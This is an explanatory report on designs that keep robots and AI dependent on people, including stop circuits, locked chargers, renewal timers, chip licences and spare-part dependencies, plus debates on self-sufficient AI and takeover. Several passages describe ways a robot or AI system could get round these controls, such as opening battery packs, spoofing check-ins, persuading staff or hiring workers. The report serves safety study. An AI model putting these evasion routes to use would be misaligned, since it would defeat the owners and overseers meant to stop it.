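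The regulation's rules on "substantial modification" could also become important for robots that rebuild themselves. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan, that creates or increases a risk, and that requires new protective measures. Adding a third arm might qualify, but replacing a worn leg with an identical one would not. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, but this rule was written for people and companies. If a robot made the change by itself, a court would presumably hold the company using it responsible.

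### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has a more explicit rule on stopping, which applies to AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly and override its decisions. These powers need only be "appropriate and proportionate".

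Until this summer, Article 14 of the AI Act was due to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery from August 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, took machinery out of the Act's direct requirements for high-risk products so that manufacturers would not face two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by August 2, 2028. So for about 18 months from January 2027, a factory humanoid in Europe will be subject to the Machinery Regulation's own stop rules but generally not to Article 14.

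However, Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to AI systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for. A security robot that used facial recognition to identify passers-by could fall into this group.

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French workplace-safety organisation EUROGIP, points out that how much the new machinery requirements protect people will depend on how the Commission writes them. It is unclear whether they will cover the software that decides when and where a robot charges. The amending law narrows the term "safety component" to AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes AI meant only for automation, convenience or better performance. A manufacturer could argue that a charging planner belongs in the excluded group. But the requirements will also cover high-risk AI systems that are themselves machinery, which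 might include the whole robot and its planner.

### Rules that stop a machine when nobody acts

So far, these rules mostly ensure that someone can stop a robot by command. Under two provisions of the Machinery Regulation, a robot can also stop without anyone giving a command.

Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must have a "supervisory function", a remote link through which a supervisor receives information and can stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. A company that switched off its supervision system would therefore stop every robot that depended on it, even if their batteries were full.

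The regulation defines supervision as "non permanent", so a supervisor doesn't have to be looking at the screen. A warehouse could run all night with the system switched on and nobody at the desk. The regulation also permits use of the remote controls only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or through a camera. Taken literally, a broken camera could disable the remote stop when somebody needed it, and the robot's own safety system would have to detect the problem.

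The second provision requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if it receives no "validation signal" within a specified time. This is a renewal timer, which shuts a machine down unless an authorised person or system renews its permission within a set period. A robot with such a timer would stop if its operator's control unit failed, even with a full battery and a charger next to it. But the provision covers machines that a driver steers from a distance, not those that run themselves. The regulation also does not specify whether a person must send the signal or a computer may send it automatically.

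Both provisions make a robot depend on a signal rather than on energy or spare parts. None of the robot rules described above requires a robot to run down if people stop looking after it.

Rules for satellites are more relevant to self-powered robots, because nobody can reach a satellite to switch it off by hand. Article 22 of the Radio Regulations, the treaty through which countries share the radio spectrum, requires satellites to carry devices that can end their transmissions immediately by remote command. In US law, the *Space station* section of the Code of Federal Regulations similarly requires that amateur satellites be able to stop transmitting by remote command whenever the Federal Communications Commission orders it.

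US law also accepts a battery that runs out or a timer that expires as a way to stop a commercial satellite's transmissions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cessation of emissions* section requires devices that will "ensure definite cessation of emissions", and gives as examples "battery life, timing devices, ground command, etc."

The one-sentence rule sets no deadline and covers only radio signals, so a satellite that has gone silent may still drift into another's path. The list also seems to let an operator rely on ground command alone, which failed for months on Galaxy 15 in 2010. Intelsat afterwards added a timer, which is the kind of device the rule describes.

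## Which designs keep a robot dependent on people, and what do they cost?

Safety rules for robots mostly require a working stop button. Manufacturers and owners can also wire the stop so that software can't interfere with it, or build a robot that stops unless people keep supplying it with energy, permission, parts or repairs. All of these designs have drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong, and some create new hazards.

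### A stop circuit that software cannot alter

An emergency stop is most dependable when its own wiring connects the button to the switches that feed the motors. A bug in the robot's main computer can't affect the stop, and neither can an intruder or an AI system that controls that computer. Industrial arms and wheeled robots routinely have such stops. On mobile robots from the Danish company MiR, pressing the emergency button cuts power to the motors, and springs push the brakes on, according to MiR's *Safety functions overview*. Someone must then release every emergency button and press Restart on the robot itself.

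Cutting power safely is harder when a robot has legs. DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* describes a button on the back of the four-legged Spot that cuts power to its motors. This makes the robot drop, so Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* advises customers to have it sit first where possible.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a safety system that detects and evaluates hazards and makes a humanoid react. The system deliberately leaves the power on and orders the robot to stop in a standing position. The paper leaves the category of this stop uncertain because it depends on what happens inside the robot, beyond the equipment that the certification would cover. The safe posture that Sun and colleagues chose for their humanoid, standing with both feet on the ground and both arms raised, also needs working motors.

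Engineers can make shutdown less dependent on the robot's software by building a delay into the circuit. Pressing the button signals the robot to sit down and starts a timer that cuts the power five seconds later, whatever the robot has done. If the software fails to make the robot sit in that time, the robot will fall.

Even a good circuit occasionally fails. In a 2025 announcement on Business Wire, Agility rates the safety functions of Digit's onboard safety computer at "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Over the 36,500 hours that Agility plans for a Digit 5, each robot would have up to a 4% chance of such a failure, which means up to three or four failures in a fleet of 100. A failure matters only if somebody needs to stop the robot before a technician finds the fault.

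The circuit also adds parts, testing and time to a product that companies are hurrying to sell. Tech Briefs reports that in 2025 Melonee Wise, Agility's chief product officer, complained that humanoids lacked even a simple red-button stop. Agility sells its robots partly on safety, so she had an interest in saying this. A former Figure employee, Robert Gründel, alleges in a lawsuit that the company removed a safety feature for the sake of appearance. According to the law firm DDG, he also says that Figure dismissed him days after he warned about the end of its safety certification work. KM Journal reports that Figure calls the allegations false and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

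### Energy behind a lock

A stop circuit works only if someone or something triggers it. A charging room that only staff can open needs no trigger, but the robot could still charge from a socket in the corridor. The manufacturer can prevent this by building the lock into the battery.

A lithium battery pack normally contains a small controller that disconnects the cells if they overheat. The manufacturer could program it to refuse any charger that can't identify itself:

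1. The battery sends the charger a random number.
2. The charger combines the number with a secret key and sends back the result.
3. The battery checks the result and accepts current only if it is right.
4. The charger tests the battery in the same way before supplying any current.

The number changes each time, so a recording of an old exchange is useless. The battery's check stops the robot from using an improvised charger at an ordinary socket. The charger's check lets the owner block one robot while the rest of the fleet keeps charging.

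Laptop makers already use checks like these, mostly against counterfeit batteries. No humanoid maker seems to advertise one as a way to keep control of its robots. Customers might not welcome one, because it would force them to buy every battery from the same company.

A robot with good hands could get around the lock by opening the pack and wiring up the cells directly, though it would risk starting a fire. It could also use packs that are already charged. If the station is staffed, a capable machine might hire or persuade the staff to help it.

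Staffing is expensive as well. A Digit 5 working around the clock needs almost 15 charges a day. If a person took one minute to approve each charge, a fleet of 100 would need about 24 hours of approvals a day, so someone would have to be at the station on every shift. The owner could let staff approve a whole shift's charging at once, but that approval would then work as a timer, and the robots could keep recharging until the shift ended.

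### Renewal timers

A renewal timer, like the 21-day one that Intelsat added to the satellite Galaxy 15, can stop a robot even if nobody has noticed that it has gone wrong.

Spot has a timer like this. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* explains that the customer registers one or more outside devices, such as a tablet, and sets how often each must check in. If one misses its deadline, the motors lose power. Each check-in must include the last number the robot sent, with every binary digit flipped. This shows that the link is live and that the device isn't repeating an old message. Anybody can flip digits, though, so something else has to verify the sender's identity. The customer can set a maximum period of 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours, for the device whose link Spot verifies in its firmware.

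A robot can also stop in stages. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, the robot records the lost contact after 10 seconds, starts returning along its route after 15, switches off its motors after 25 and shuts down completely after 60. Stages matter more for a robot that works with people. A robot lifting a patient out of bed when its permission runs out needs time to lower the patient and call a nurse.

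These timers protect against a lost radio link better than against a machine that works against its operators. A program can send the check-ins with nobody watching. Software with access to the robot can remove a Keepalive policy at any time, and Spot can run without one. The E-Stop timer is also optional since version 3.3 of Spot's software; before that, Spot would not power its motors unless the customer had set one up.

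The owner also has to choose the timer's length, T. A longer T lets a robot run longer after people stop renewing its permission, but a shorter one causes more false stops, in which the owner wants the robot to work but the renewal doesn't get through.

Suppose a robot tries to renew once an hour, each attempt fails one time in ten, and the robot stops after T hours without a success. With a three-hour timer, it stops after three failures in a row. The chance that three attempts in a row all fail is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. With a six-hour timer, it takes six failures in a row, and the chance falls to 1 in a million. If p is the chance that one attempt fails, the average time until a false stop is (p^(−T) − 1)/(1 − p) hours.

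| Timer | Chance that every attempt fails | Average time between false stops, one robot | The same for a fleet of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 in 10 | 10 hours | 6 minutes |
| 3 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 46 days | 11 hours |
| 6 hours | 1 in a million | 127 years | 15 months |

Six hours looks like an excellent choice because it allows much less unsupervised running than the 18 hours Spot permits and almost never stops a robot by mistake.

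But the table's figures hold only if each attempt fails independently, and in a regional outage they all fail together. If the network goes down for ten hours once a year, a six-hour timer stops every robot in the fleet once a year, instead of one robot every 15 months. The owner therefore has to set T by the longest outage the fleet should survive, rather than by the everyday failure rate, and a robot that goes wrong can then run for that long too. A second route for renewals, such as a worker carrying a signed permission to the robots on a memory stick, would allow a shorter timer.

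### San Francisco's blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. The city's driverless taxis stopped because they were waiting for people, not because of a renewal timer.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that the remote workers fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions.

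Waymo (2026) reported to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. This count is meant to cover stops in which a car can't proceed without outside help, but it also includes some ordinary traffic delays. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car, which fits Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car.

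According to SFCTA, one stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, and Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that workers may have to free such cars in a particular order.

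Requests for confirmation surged at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars.

The blackout also shows how one event can defeat several safeguards at once. It caused the flood of requests and knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). It cut power at some of Waymo's own facilities too, so the company started calling cars back at about 3 p.m. An owner who relied on locked chargers and a renewal timer to control a fleet could lose both at the same time, and the robots would then stop wherever they were.

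Waymo responded by making its cars less dependent on people. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at unlit traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as one of its directors says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This is a sensible way to keep ambulances moving, and other companies will probably do the same when a safeguard that depends on people fails in public. Waymo has also added alerts for sudden surges in requests, which help the remote workers without replacing them.

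### Permission built into chips

Several proposals would apply the renewal timer to the chips that run AI systems. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that halt unless they keep receiving permission, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline in an unknown place.

Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks". A block generates a random number, and whoever has the authority to approve the chip's use signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing some simple but essential job, such as routing data across the chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of a large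 AI chip.

Petrie designed this to prevent the unauthorised use of chips in large numbers, not to control robots. In a robot that maintains itself, the allowance would still start at zero whenever the chip powered on, so the robot would need new permission to work even if another robot replaced its flat battery. But the allowance counts operations rather than hours, so a robot that stayed in sleep mode most of the time could make a day's allowance last for weeks.

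The designer would also have to choose which chip to lock. Locking the chip that balances a humanoid would make the robot fall, while locking only the chip that plans its work would leave it standing still. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a gentler option, in which a chip runs at reduced capacity once its licence has expired. A robot might then have enough computing power to walk back to its dock but not enough to work.

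The main weakness is the signing key. A thief could use it to issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which calls this kind of licensing a "pause button", also warns about forged licences. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to use the key together, keeping backups of it in different places, and making licences last for days in case the network fails.

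The security blocks are only a proposal, and new chips take years to design and longer to replace old ones. Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a design meant to be ready within a year, ideally as an update to chips already sold. But a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat that design by compromising a single point.

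In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests that industrial AI hardware should keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all sign once a week. The signatures would work for every device or for none, which makes it hard for a government to exempt its own army. Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. He calls the idea a stopgap, because ordinary computers would catch up within about five years.

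Applied to robots, this scheme could halt all of them at once, but not just the one that is misbehaving. Any of the three organisations could also halt everything by accident. If each had a 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, independently of the others, the world's AI hardware would halt about every 34 weeks. Granting permission a few weeks ahead would prevent most of these halts, but it would delay a deliberate halt by the same amount.

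### Parts that only people can supply

Engineers who study self-copying machines have long worried about how to stop the copying. One answer is to make the machine need a "vitamin", a component it can't make itself or find in its surroundings. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, write that such designs make copying outside a controlled setting almost impossible.

Designers can make robots depend on people for information as well as materials. In what Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, the machines that do the building don't store the plans. A central computer sends them each instruction as they need it, so construction stops if people switch off the transmitter. This design also makes the machines smaller, simpler and quicker to reassign, which is unusual for a safety measure. But anyone who takes over the central computer controls every machine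 at once.

Freitas and Merkle helped draft the Foresight Guidelines, a voluntary code that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, completed in 2000. The code covers self-copying molecular machines, which nobody has built. It recommends that they depend completely on a single artificial fuel or on artificial vitamins, need broadcast signals to copy themselves, and carry termination dates. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the code might be "a bit too cautious".

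A "vitamin" is a part that a robot needs but cannot make. Computer chips are already vitamins for ordinary robots, and a manufacturer could deliberately add another by making joints that work only with a controller it has signed. This would guard against a fleet that maintains itself with scrap and copied parts, but the robots would keep working until their spares ran out. It would also leave customers with useless machines if the manufacturer went bankrupt.

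Biologists have measured how well this kind of dependence holds. To keep engineered bacteria from spreading, they change the meaning of one three-letter "word" in the genetic code. The word normally makes the cell stop building a protein, but in the altered bacteria it makes the cell add an amino acid that doesn't occur in nature. They then put the word in the middle of genes that the cell can't live without. If the amino acid is missing, the cell can't finish the proteins those genes encode, and it dies.

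Some cells escape through mutations. The US National Institutes of Health recommends fewer than one escape per 100 million cells, as *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch* explains. The designs vary enormously:

- In *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid*, the cells needed the amino acid for one protein, which protected them from a toxin. About one cell division in 71,000 produced an escaper.
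- *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* reports 18 strains that each needed a drug to switch on one essential gene. Between 2 and 29 cells in a million escaped, though most of these figures are upper limits.
- The bacteria in *Titrating bacterial growth and chemical biosynthesis* had fewer than four escapes per ten billion cells over 15 days.
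- *Genetic Code Expansion* describes a strain by Rovner and colleagues that needed the amino acid in three essential genes. They detected no escapes at all.

Even a strain that just met the official limit would produce about 10,000 escapers per litre of dense culture, which holds about a trillion cells. *A Metagenome-Based Methodology to Track Genomically Recoded Strains* adds that such systems work robustly in laboratories, but researchers have studied them much less in open environments.

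Bacterial escape rates don't carry over to robots. Bacteria escape through random mutation in vast populations. There are only thousands of humanoids, but a capable robot could deliberately look for a way out and share it with the rest of the fleet. The design lessons carry over better. *Alternative Biochemistries for Alien Life* reports that building the dependence into several places in a few essential genes brings the escape rate far below the official limit. It also warns that a protein may regain its function if the cell inserts an ordinary amino acid instead of the synthetic one. Similarly, a vitamin for robots won't keep them dependent if a part from another supplier fits.

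Having several dependencies also helps only if no single change can bypass them all. Rovner and colleagues deleted some of the cell's own machinery for reading the genetic code, presumably because one mutation there could have made all three genes work again. A robot with a locked battery, a locked joint and a locked chip is similarly vulnerable if all three locks depend on the same signing key.

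### Limits on robots that service robots

Robots could undo most of these safeguards for one another. One humanoid could give another a charged battery, press its Restart button after an emergency stop, or replace a controller that has a lock with one that doesn't. The owner could therefore limit what robots may do to other robots. The most useful limits would probably be narrow, such as a rule that only a person may reset an emergency stop or work on the stop circuit or the timer.

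A button press, as required on MiR's robots, is weak proof that a person is there, because a humanoid robot could press the button too. A code on a supervisor's phone would be better, as long as the robot can't read the phone. Written rules alone would not restrain a robot whose software works against its operators. Physical separation is hard to combine with useful work, because a robot that carries batteries to a shelf can also carry one to a stranded robot.

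The Foresight Guidelines suggest routing control signals through the whole device so that its parts don't work separately. Modular robots such as Truss Links can rebuild themselves only because each link works separately, so this design would take away their main advantage. The guidelines also call for records that make every copy traceable, which would restrict the robots much less. An owner could at least see from a log of who repaired what that one robot had been reviving others.

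Banning robots from all repair work would be expensive. In a fleet of 100 robots that each fail every 500 hours, people would do almost five repairs a day. If robots could handle nine faults in ten, people would do about one repair every two days. An owner could keep most of that saving by letting robots do the repairs and having a person approve each restart, which might take a minute.

Humanoid robots can currently do little to repair one another, so the question of how to keep them dependent on people for repairs rarely comes up. Designing in that dependence as a deliberate safeguard is still mostly a proposal.

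### Stops that strangers can use

A remote stop gives control of the robot to whoever can send the signal, and robots have poor security. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including the G1, the humanoid that Sun and colleagues used to test their stopping monitor. The flaw is in the Bluetooth link that owners use to set up the robot's Wi-Fi. According to *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker can put a command where the Wi-Fi details belong, and the robot runs it with full privileges.

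IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that an infected robot could scan for other Unitree robots nearby and take them over with no further help from the attacker. This is another reason to limit contact between robots. In August 2026, a researcher disclosed two more ways to take control of a version of Unitree's G1. One starts over Bluetooth and reaches the computer that controls movement. When The Hacker News published *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), it could not confirm that any released update fixed these flaws.

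An intruder with that much access could make the robot ignore a stop order that passes through its software, or send one at the worst moment. A separate circuit prevents the first attack but not necessarily the second. If the circuit's remote input can only stop the robot, a hijacker can use it only to halt the fleet, though a halt can still cause harm, as San Francisco's ambulance crews have found.

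Jamming a robot's radio link is easier still, because it needs no break-in. Half a minute of jamming stops a robot with a 25-second timer, but an attacker would have to jam one with a six-hour timer for six hours. Fear of attackers, like fear of outages, therefore pushes owners towards longer timers, which let robots run unsupervised for longer.

Stricter security makes a robot harder to stop in an emergency. A firefighter who finds a humanoid blocking a stairwell, for example, won't have the password. It therefore makes sense to let anyone use the stop button on the robot's body and to require a key only for the remote stop. Pranksters will occasionally press the button, but they have to be standing next to the robot to do it.

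### The pull towards round-the-clock work

Customers buy robots partly to avoid having people on site at night. When Agility gave its Digit robot a longer-lasting battery and the ability to dock by itself, it said it had designed the features with customers to help them deploy whole fleets (Edwards, 2025, *Agility Robotics adds new capabilities to its humanoid robot*).

The incentive is strong. At the prices Agility has given investors, a Digit costs about $380,000 over five years, including software and maintenance. That is about $10 per working hour if the robot works 20 hours a day, every day. If it could work only while somebody was on duty to approve its charging, for one eight-hour shift a day, it would cost about $26 per hour. The true gap is probably smaller, because a robot that works less should last longer and need fewer repairs, but most warehouse managers would still take it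 into account.

Safeguards that need a person only occasionally face much less of this pressure. A supervisor could renew the whole fleet's permission to run at the start of each morning shift, and the robots could still work all night. With a 36-hour timer, the supervisor could renew it up to 12 hours late without any robot stopping. The owner would pay for about a minute of work a day, but would have to accept that a robot nobody could command might keep running for up to 36 hours.

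## If machines still need people, does that give people control?

A locked charger or an expiring permission controls one fleet of robots. Robots and AI systems as a whole depend on the people who run power plants, mines and chip factories. As long as machines need people, this dependence seems to limit any AI system that turned against humanity, because the system would be cutting off its own supplies. It gives people control only if the people the machines need are able and willing to refuse.

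### What self-sufficient AI would require

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. AI would be self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The definition covers the chips that AI runs on, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

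Her account of what this would take goes roughly like this:

1. Robots keep the power stations and data centres in repair, so that the AI systems don't lose power.
2. The AI systems make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips.
3. When those savings run out, robots mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new data centres and power stations.
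4. The AI systems find substitutes for materials and energy sources that run short. They also cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and with dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

If people still did the physical work at power plants, even AI systems capable of running the grid might not be able to build enough robots to take over that work before the grid failed.

AI systems that killed everyone before reaching this point would be "taking themselves down with us", as Cotra puts it. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, makes the same argument in more detail. The graphics processors that run most AI last about five to seven years. Making new ones involves one of the world's most complicated supply chains, and much of the knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship.

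These needs are not equally urgent. The machines would need electricity from the first day, but they could go without new chips for a while. If the chips in a data centre ranged evenly in age from new to six years old, and each lasted six years, half would still work after three years. So a system that could keep the power on would have some time to learn to make chips. One reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it overlooks such partial solutions. But AI Impacts had already argued, fairly, that a system that hadn't practised would be risking its future on untested skills.

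The argument also assumes that the system cares about its future. AI Impacts grants that a system without long-term goals might destroy itself along with humanity, though such a system would also have less reason to seek power. A system that overestimated its own abilities could also kill the people it still needed. Dependence on people gives a competent planner a reason not to kill everyone, but doesn't physically prevent it from doing so.

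RAND, an American research institute, arrived at a similar condition in 2025 while studying whether AI could cause human extinction. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by the study's leader, Michael Vermeer, explains that the team set out to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change, and found that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. It could not rule out extinction from the other two, though both would be immensely hard to carry out. People are numerous and widely spread, and a disease that killed 99.99% of them would still leave more than 800,000 alive.

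The team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and carry on without people once society began to collapse.

The last of these is easier to meet than Cotra's standard. The machines would only need to keep running, perhaps on stockpiled parts, until they had killed the last survivors, and they would not need to make any more chips. The third condition matters just as much here, because it means even a plan to kill everyone would start by recruiting people.

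### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated this with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), published in the magazine Asterisk. He gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

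Part of the disagreement is about robot hands. Lee points out that dancing is fairly easy for robots, while picking something up without crushing it is hard, because a human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Cotra suspects that humanoids are held back more by poor software than by poor bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were. She wonders whether someone could build an excellent hand for $100 million, which would show that the obstacle is cost rather than ignorance. Lee concedes that clumsy hands might not matter much if robots were cheap and reliable, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

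Reliability worries Lee more. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two and needs repair after a few days. Even simple robots can spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour, and expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, and suspects a mixture of repair work, human labour and low profits.

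AI can be self-sufficient only if its robots last long enough. A robot workforce can grow only if making a new robot, including the mining and chipmaking behind it, takes less labour than one robot provides in its lifetime. If a robot wore out after a week of continuous work, replacing it would have to take less than 168 robot-hours. If it lasted the 36,500 hours Agility plans for its Digit 5, replacing it could take over 200 times as much labour. Repairs use up labour too. If each robot needed a new elbow motor every week, and making and fitting one took 20 robot-hours, repairs would take up about 12% of the workforce's time. At present, people would have to do most of this work, because robots can do few of their own repairs.

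The number of robots also matters. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable humanoids. Cotra talks of millions of bodies rather than hundreds of millions, and notes that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids. The table starts from 10,000 in the first year and doesn't subtract robots that wear out.

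| Humanoids needed | Production doubles every year | Production quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 9 years | 6 years |
| 100 million | 14 years | 8 years |
| 1 billion | 17 years | 10 years |

Both forecasts are therefore consistent with fast growth in production. Doubling production every year is enough to meet Cotra's ten years if a few million humanoids are sufficient, but production has to quadruple every year if a billion are necessary. The larger difference is over when to start counting the years, because Lee doesn't think today's humanoids are good enough to start now.

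They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will get better at working things out from textbooks and experiments.

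Companies already pay to collect practical knowledge of simpler work. In October, HUMXN (2026) announced that it would cover the cost of plumbing, electrical and other home services for qualifying households in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami, and use the visits as training data for robots. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* reports that wearable sensors record video of the work. Home repair is very different from chipmaking, but chipmakers could record their technicians in the same way. It is less clear that they would gain much. Lee doubts that a factory would produce chips much faster without its staff, while Cotra expects the main benefit to be that companies could open more factories.

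Lee also thinks that matching some abilities of the human body, such as working for hours or healing a cut finger, might take a radically different kind of technology. He points out that engineers have built aeroplanes that outperform birds in some respects but are nowhere near building a mechanical bird that can land on a branch. Cotra replies that self-sufficient AI might arrive first by a route that doesn't need humanoid robots. Very intelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that AI might eventually manage this but thinks it could take decades.

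The longest forecast relies on the weakest method, which is asking chatbots. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply and communication. Yamakawa asked chatbots to rate how hard each would be to develop with different amounts of human help, on a scale from 1 (months to several years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). In four of the five rounds, the ratings rose as the help decreased. He concludes that AI would probably need over a century to become independent without people.

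In the fifth round, Google's Gemini reversed its ratings from the round before. It now rated most of the technologies as easier to develop without people, and easiest of all in space. Yamakawa warns against putting much trust in any of these predictions. The list of technologies is also flawed, because one of its hardest items is the ability to follow human ethics, which AI would hardly need to survive in a world without humans. The list is still a useful reminder of how many abilities AI would need at once.

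### Needing somebody is different from needing the owner

Even if Lee is right that machines will need people for another 50 years, the owner of an AI system can't count on being one of those people. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical work.

How much control people have depends partly on how many of them the machines need. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. She can imagine an economy in which millions of robots do nearly everything and a few thousand people do the rest, following an AI system's instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks the number of people would be far larger, because the jobs left to them are scattered. If the economy needs a mineral from Chile, someone has to be at the mine there to do whatever the robots can't.

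A rough calculation supports him. If AI needs 30 million people today and automation does 99% of their work, the remaining work would fill 300,000 jobs. But if that work is spread over 100,000 sites that each need one person present at all times, staffing them takes about 420,000 people working 40 hours a week, however little they have to do.

Cotra worries about what happens when the number of people needed falls to thousands or hundreds. A takeover might then need only a small group of people whom the AI system had coerced or who had willingly changed sides.

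How easily the system can replace people matters as much as how many it needs. If it needs *n* people and *N* people could do the work, it can continue as long as a share *n*/*N* of them agree. Suppose it needs 10,000 people who can follow instructions through an earpiece, and ten million could do that. It can continue if one in a thousand agrees. If it needs 10,000 chip engineers and only 12,000 exist, any 2,001 of them can stop it by refusing. So an AI system that supplies the expertise itself makes its workers less able to stop it, even if it employs just as many of them.

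Services that let AI agents hire people already exist. The best known, RentAHuman, opened in February 2026 and now advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people who will do tasks such as inspecting a shopfront or collecting a package. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 tasks on the site two weeks after it opened. The median pay was $25 per worker. Requesters had posted 99 of the tasks through software channels rather than the website, though people can use those channels too. The site labelled the requester as human for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 posted through software channels, so workers could not reliably tell whether a person or an AI agent was hiring them.

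There is little evidence that AI agents hire many people this way. YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings in May for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* and found that requesters had cancelled more than half. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 showed no worker in any of the available places. Of the 779 listings that offered real tasks, 72 came from accounts labelled as agents or bots, and those accounts used only 20 names. One rival site had a single listing and another had none. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions against generalising from the early RentAHuman figures until researchers repeat the measurements elsewhere.

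A shop in San Francisco is a clearer example of an AI system acting as an employer. Andon Labs, the company behind the butter-delivery test, signed a three-year lease and left the rest to an AI agent called Luna. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna advertised for staff and interviewed them by phone. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. They greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

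Luna can't do without its staff, but Andon Labs has control because it is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. It can therefore close the shop whether or not they agree. To escape its owner, an AI system would need willing workers and money that the owner couldn't freeze. Banks and payment companies may therefore have more power over such a system than the people it hires. Their power is limited, though, since thirteen of the tasks in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample offered payment in cryptocurrency.

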